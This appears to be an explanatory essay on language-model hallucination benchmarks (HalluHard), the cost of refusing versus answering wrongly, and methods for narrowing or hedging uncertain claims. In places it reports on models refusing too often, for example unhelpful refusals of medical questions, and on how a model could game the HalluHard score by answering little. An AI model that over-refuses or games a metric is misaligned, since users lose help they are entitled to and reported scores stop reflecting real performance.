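Artificial Analysis also includes these results in its Intelligence Index, an overall ranking of models. Accuracy counts for 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. With these weights, policies A, B and C would score 6.0, 9.4 and 8.8 out of 15 points. The ranking therefore rewards some abstention, unlike the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticised. However, a model that declined every question would score 5 points, the same as a model that answered every question and got half right.

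### HalluHard

Short questions are a poor guide to how models behave in a long conversation. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, point out that GPT-5 with web search gets about 95% of SimpleQA right, which is close to the limit set by errors in the test. HalluHard starts with 950 questions, 250 each about legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. Another model writes a follow-up question after each of the tested model's first two replies, so every conversation has three turns.

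The model must cite a source for every factual claim, except in programming. A separate system extracts the claims, finds and reads the sources, including full PDFs, and counts a claim as a hallucination if its source does not exist or does not support it. In programming, the system instead checks for invented packages, functions and arguments. Fan and colleagues compared the system with two human annotators on more than 120 claims about research papers. Its judgements matched theirs 97% of the time on whether a source was correct and 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim.

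The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives these average rates:

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | about 30% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search prevented invented sources much better than it prevented claims that the sources did not support. On the research questions, search cut the share of Opus's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7%, and the share with unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. With search, 6.4% of GPT-5.2's claims had a faulty reference, but 51.6% had unsupported content. A reader who checks only that a cited paper exists would therefore miss most of the errors.

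Errors also became more common as conversations went on, because each reply drew on earlier ones. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. Programming was the exception, with fewer errors in later turns. The researchers suggest this is because the requests narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

The hallucination rates include true claims for which the model cited the wrong source, so they do not mean that 30% or 60% of what the models wrote was false. Without search, the model has to cite sources from memory. HalluHard's questions are also deliberately hard. GPT-5's rate on them without search was 71.8%. Fan and colleagues note that OpenAI found a rate of about 1% for the GPT-5 family, even without browsing, on LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented topics.

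The test also measures only one side of the trade-off. Its hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number of checkable claims, so declining a question adds to neither number. A model could score well by making a few safe claims and leaving most of the question unanswered.

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions, some about invented things and others about obscure real ones, such as rarely cited papers and works in local galleries. According to The Decoder, the models tended to decline questions about invented things but more often made up answers about real but obscure ones. The researchers think that a few fragments in the training data are enough to make a model answer, but not to make it answer correctly. Anthropic's work on half-familiar names in Claude suggested something similar. A test that used only invented names would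 therefore overstate how well models abstain on the questions people actually ask.

### Who bears the cost

The best policy depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The table gives each policy's total score if a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses the number of points shown.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
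| 0.1 | 560 | 540 | 389 |
| 1 | 200 | 450 | 380 |
| 10 | −3,400 | −450 | 290 |

Policy A is best if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than one-sixth of a point, and C is best if it is more than about 1.8 points. Someone trying to remember the name of a film probably loses little from a wrong suggestion, and may recognise the right one. A wrong answer about the dose of a medicine can do far more harm than a right one does good, especially if the user can easily ask a pharmacist instead.

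The same calculation applies to the current models. Gemini 4 Carbon is a better choice than Claude Fable 5.1 if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half a point. Gemini 4 Argon is better than Carbon only if the penalty is at least about 4 points, and that threshold could be much higher because Argon's accuracy may be well below 48%. These comparisons assume that the user's questions resemble those in the test and that the models can't use search.

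Declining also has a downside, which the table leaves out. Suppose a wrong answer loses 3 points. If declining loses nothing, policy C beats policy B by 360 points to 250. If declining loses half a point, because the user has to wait for an appointment or has nobody else to ask, B beats C by 75 to 60. A medical chatbot for patients who cannot easily see a doctor should therefore answer somewhat more often than one for patients who can, even though a wrong answer is equally dangerous to both.

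The type of refusal matters too. In an example from AbstentionBench, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the user has not mentioned. Asking for the weight delays the user by a few seconds, whereas only saying "I can't give medical advice" may leave the user to guess the dose.

Excessive refusals and wrong answers often affect different people. The user notices a refusal immediately and can complain or try another chatbot. A wrong answer may go unnoticed, and it may harm someone else, such as a doctor's patient or a lawyer's client. A developer who relies on complaints and user ratings will therefore probably hear more about excessive refusals than about wrong answers that sounded right.

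Refusals also affect some users more than others. If a model declines whenever a subject is unfamiliar, most people will rarely notice, but someone with a rare disease may be refused repeatedly. That person is also more likely to get a wrong answer when the model does reply, and may have few other sources to consult. Averages over all users hide this disparity, much as good average calibration can hide overconfidence on a narrow topic such as island birds.

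A general-purpose chatbot serves both film fans and medical patients, so no single refusal rate suits all its users. A developer who controls the application can set a different confidence threshold for each use, but this is harder if training has already fixed how often the model declines. In a general chatbot, the model has to infer the stakes from the question itself. It may sometimes be able to give a narrower or hedged answer instead of answering in full or declining.

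## Narrowing a claim instead of refusing

A model that is unsure of a claim can often make a weaker one that is true. If a user asks when a retired surveyor was born, "14 March 1946" may be wrong, and "I don't know" may leave out something the model has learned. "In the 1940s" could be correct and useful.

### Scope, precision and confidence

Suppose the 80 night-shift nurses in the light-therapy trial slept an average of 47 minutes longer. A model summarises this as "light therapy gives nurses 47 more minutes of sleep a night", which is too broad. The table shows three ways to weaken the sentence.

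| What changes | Resulting sentence |
|---|---|
| Scope | In a trial, 80 night-shift nurses slept an average of 47 minutes longer after light therapy |
| Precision | Light therapy gives nurses more sleep |
| Confidence | I am about 60% sure that light therapy gives nurses 47 more minutes of sleep a night |

Only the change of scope limits the sentence to what the trial found. The less precise version would still be true if other nurses gained 20 minutes, but it is about nurses in general, including those who work by day. The version with a stated confidence shows that there is doubt, but not whether it concerns the nurses, the number of minutes or the therapy itself. Ellinger and Groh (2026) make the same point about dates in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*. "Probably March 10, 1879" does not show whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt.

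Narrowing a claim's scope or making it less precise can make it more likely to be true. "All birds fly" implies "most birds fly", so the second claim is at least as probable as the first. Adding "probably" doesn't change the claim itself or its chance of being true.

A scope qualifier can be very short. When chatbots gave Full Fact the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, adding "in England" or "in Scotland" would have corrected the answer.

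### Removing doubtful claims

In a long answer, a system can withhold some claims and keep others. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, set the threshold for this in much the same way as conformal abstention does for whole answers:

1. GPT-4 answers a question and splits its answer into separate claims, such as a person's occupation and place of birth.
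2. The system scores each claim. In the most promising version, GPT-4 writes five more answers to the same question, and a claim scores higher if more of them support it.
3. The researchers check every claim in a calibration set of answers. For each answer, they find the lowest threshold that removes all the false claims.
4. They sort these thresholds from lowest to highest and choose one that is high enough for the desired share of answers. With 49 calibration answers and a target of 80%, they choose the 40th.
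5. When the system answers a new question, it removes every claim that scores below the chosen threshold, and GPT-4 joins the rest into a text.

If n is the number of calibration answers and α is the tolerated error rate, then

1 − α ≤ P(every remaining claim is right) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

In the example, the probability is between 80% and 82%. The proof uses the same counting argument as conformal abstention.

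Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 questions from each of three datasets, and checked the claims themselves. The figures are approximate.

| Task | Answers with no false claim, before | After | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FActScore) | 25–30% | 80% | half |
| Search queries (Natural Questions) | 78% | 93% | a quarter |
| Maths problems (MATH) | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

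The guarantee applies to whole answers, so with a target of 80%, up to one answer in five may contain a false claim. An empty answer counts as correct. In one case, the filter removed everything GPT-4 had written about a Colombian high jumper, leaving only a statement of uncertainty and advice to use a search engine.

As with conformal abstention, the method's guarantee holds only on average over questions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) credits Cherian and colleagues (2024) with extending the guarantee to groups of prompts. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) rescales the scores for each prompt before applying a common threshold.

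These refinements do not remove the need for good scores. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) stresses that the filter's effectiveness depends critically on them. The filter also still loses information when the model can search for documents. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that a stricter target can leave fewer claims or none. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) found that when agents decide what to search for, stricter targets leave fewer answers with any claims, but the retrieved evidence fully supports a larger share of the answers that still have some.

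### Making a claim less specific

Removing a claim can discard more information than necessary. The filter deleted a Canadian journalist's birth date, 30 July 1942, from GPT-4's biography of him, although "born in the 1940s" might have been safe to include. The theory behind conformal factuality allows for such weaker claims, but Mohri and Hashimoto only removed claims in their experiments. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) points out that removal is also little use for short answers, because a reply to a simple question may contain only one claim, and removing it leaves no answer.

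In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) replace uncertain claims with less specific ones. The model splits its answer into claims and states its confidence in each. For every claim below a set threshold, it writes progressively less specific versions, ending with no claim at all, and states its confidence in each version. The system keeps the most specific version above the threshold, and the model rewrites the answer.

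To compare this with removal, Goren and colleagues measured how much information each claim carries:

I = 1 − ln(number of people the claim fits) / ln(number of all people)

Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.4 million people. "Born in London" fits 20,313 of them and has an information score of 0.39, while "born in England" fits 135,340 and scores 0.28. Replacing London with England therefore keeps about 70% of the information, whereas deleting the claim keeps none.

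The table shows the area under the risk-coverage curve, multiplied by 100, and lower values are better. Here, coverage is the share of information kept, and risk is the share of claims that a Wikipedia search did not support.

| Test | Model | Removing claims | Weakening claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore | GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 |
| FactScore | Average of five models | 47.2 | 38.5 |
| LongFact | GPT-5.2 | 14.0 | 12.5 |
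| LongFact | Average of five models | 25.8 | 22.1 |

Weakening claims was better for every model on both tests. Much of the benefit probably comes from letting the model rewrite a doubtful claim at all, since Goren and colleagues' method was on average only 7% better on FactScore and 8% better on LongFact than simply telling the model to revise each low-confidence claim.

Goren and colleagues give the example of Google's chatbot Bard, which said in 2023 that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. That is a universal claim, because it means that no earlier telescope had taken one. The narrower claim that the telescope had taken pictures of such planets would have been true. But their method would have narrowed the claim only if Bard had been unsure of the original, and they acknowledge that it may not help when a model is confident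 in a false claim.

### Training a model to choose the level of detail

Ellinger and Groh trained models to choose how much detail to give. They asked each model 20 times when or where a famous person was born or died, and found the most specific answer that at least 16 responses supported. If the responses gave different days but at least 16 agreed on the year 1879, the model learned to answer "1879". If they agreed on nothing, it learned to say "I don't know".

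The researchers score a right answer by how much it narrows down the possibilities. For a date,

G = ln(1,000/w) / ln(365,000)

where w is the length in years of the period that the answer covers. An exact day scores 1, a year 0.54 and a decade 0.36. A wrong answer loses 1 point and abstaining scores 0, so an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of (1 + G)p − 1.

Suppose a model is 30% sure of the day the surveyor was born, 85% sure of the year and 95% sure of the decade. The expected scores are −0.40 for the day, 0.31 for the year and 0.29 for the decade, so the model should give the year. A less specific answer scores lower when it is right, so the model needs more confidence to break even: 50% for a day, 65% for a year and 74% for a decade.

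The table gives average scores on dates, multiplied by 100. For the last column, the researchers cut the original model's dates to a single level of detail, which was the century for LFM2.5 and the year for the others.

| Model | Original | After training | Original, cut to one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | −73.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | 29.6 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 20.0 | 37.5 | 29.3 |
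| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 15.5 | 29.9 |

On dates, training helped every model, but for Gemma, the largest, always stopping at the year worked much better than training. The comparison somewhat favours stopping at the year, because Ellinger and Groh chose that level using the test answers. On places, training raised the three smaller models' scores and slightly lowered Gemma's.

The behaviour also spread to other kinds of question. On three further tests, all four models gave less specific answers more often when the original model's confidence was low. This did not always make the answers better overall. On types of question left out of the training, Gemma's accuracy rose from 25% to 36%, but the model also gave wrong answers where it had previously abstained. These wrong answers accounted for 916 of the 1,103 comparisons in which the original model's response was better. The 80% agreement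 rule may have encouraged Gemma to answer too often, but Ellinger and Groh did not test other thresholds.

### Stating confidence in words

A model can also keep a specific claim and tell the reader how likely it is to be true. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, judge such statements by their effect on readers. A reader studies the model's text and then assigns a probability to each possible answer to a related question. The model is linguistically calibrated if these probabilities match how often the answers are right. For example, answers that readers give a 60% probability should be right 60% of the time.

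Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. They first sampled many paragraphs on each topic and had another model combine them into one summary, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. A claim found in 90% of the samples might become "I am 90% sure that…". Fine-tuning on these summaries taught Llama to write this way. They then used reinforcement learning, with the reward set to the logarithm of the probability that a reader would assign to the right answer. Human readers would have been too slow and expensive for this stage, so smaller models acted as the readers.

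Suppose the probability that the surveyor was born in Leeds is 60%, and the probability that she was born in York is 40%. If the text leads the reader to assign these probabilities, the expected reward is 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4, or −0.67. If it leads the reader to assign 95% to Leeds and 5% to York, the expected reward is −1.23. The model therefore gets a higher expected reward by conveying its doubt, even though Leeds is the best guess in both cases.

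Both human and simulated readers made better-calibrated forecasts from this model's text than from that of a version trained only to be factual, with similar or better accuracy. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science questions and biographies, which were not part of the training. The calibration error was comparable to GPT-4's, although GPT-4 was far more accurate. In the biographies, the models trained to express confidence also made more claims that were correct but less precise, so training models to express confidence may also encourage some narrowing.

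Other researchers ask whether a hedge matches the model's own uncertainty, a property known as faithfulness. If a model is asked where a woman was born and names York in six samples out of ten, "I think it was York" is faithful, but "it was certainly York" overstates the model's confidence. Ellinger and Groh cite several attempts to make models hedge faithfully, including *MetaFaith* (2025) and a 2026 method based on reinforcement learning. Faithful wording can still mislead, because "certainly" is faithful whenever the model names York every time, even if the woman was born in Leeds.

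### How readers respond to hedges

Readers may infer more from a hedge than its literal meaning. In the survey by Peters and colleagues, respondents thought hedged conclusions applied less widely than generics, although "might" and "the study suggests" don't specify who benefits. The difference was small, as was the difference between past-tense conclusions and generics. About a fifth of the respondents were chatbots, and the survey mixed the two kinds of hedge, so it gives only a rough idea of how people respond to either. Peters and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Clelland and Haigh, in which readers rated generics as applying more widely than claims with quantifiers. Both results suggest that writing "some patients" or "patients in the trial improved" affects what readers conclude.

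The results from Band and colleagues are closer to a best case. The researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew about the answer, and many of the model's confidence statements were percentages, which leave little room for interpretation. A phrase such as "fairly sure" could mean 60% to one reader and 85% to another. Band and colleagues leave open how closely people's interpretations of such phrases match the model's use of them. In ordinary use, readers may also skip the hedge or drop it when they repeat the claim.

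Putting the same hedge on every sentence doesn't help readers decide which sentences to check, even if the hedge is well calibrated. Band and colleagues recognise this problem and show that their model used a wide range of confidence levels.

Weaker claims can be as uninformative as refusals. Ellinger and Groh compared the models' answers with generic replies such as "an author", under a rule that preferred any right answer to an abstention or an error. The generic replies won more often than they lost against every model, before and after training. A developer who rewards only correctness could therefore end up with a model whose answers contain almost no information. However, people and language models generally preferred Goren and colleagues' weakened, less detailed answers to the originals. How strongly they preferred them depended on the model that wrote the answers.

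### Whether these methods reduce overgeneralisation

These experiments tested factual accuracy, mostly on questions about particular people, places and things. None measured whether a model became less likely to accept "all ducks lay eggs" or to turn a result from 80 nurses into a claim about all nurses. Any reduction in overgeneralisation has to be inferred, and there are reasons to doubt it.

The methods act only on claims with low confidence scores. If GPT-4 wrote "all ducks lay eggs" in all five extra answers, the claim would get the highest score and the conformal filter would keep it. If many calibration answers contained such errors, the guarantee would still hold, but only because the threshold would rise until the filter also removed true claims with equally high scores. Ellinger and Groh's training has a similar weakness, because it rewards claims that a model repeats, whether or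 not they are true. If a model said in 16 of 20 responses that the island rail flies, the training would reinforce that claim.

Asking a model first whether any ducks do not lay eggs would be a better check than asking how sure it is that all ducks do. The older GPT models usually had knowledge of the exceptions to the universal claims they accepted, so asking for confidence might still help. But they accepted those claims when asked about them directly, so asking how sure they are of the same claim could repeat the error.

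Splitting an answer into claims could make it broader. "In a trial of 80 night-shift nurses, light therapy lengthened sleep" might become "the trial had 80 night-shift nurses" and "light therapy lengthens sleep". If the system then removed the first claim, only the overly broad one would remain. Each claim therefore has to keep its own limits after the split.

Summaries are a more promising use, because the system can compare each claim with the source instead of relying on the model's memory. The closest evidence comes from Singha Roy and colleagues' study of research agents, in which an instruction to match claims to the evidence helped. The study tested a prompt, so it does not show what calibration or abstention training would do.

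A researcher could test this by replacing the day, year and decade in Ellinger and Groh's method with "all", "most" and "some" as the levels of detail. The training answers would have to come from checked facts about each kind of animal, since a model may repeat a false "all". If the trained model then chose the right quantifier for animals outside its training data, and still said "all" when there were no exceptions, it would have learned to narrow its claims instead of hedging everything.
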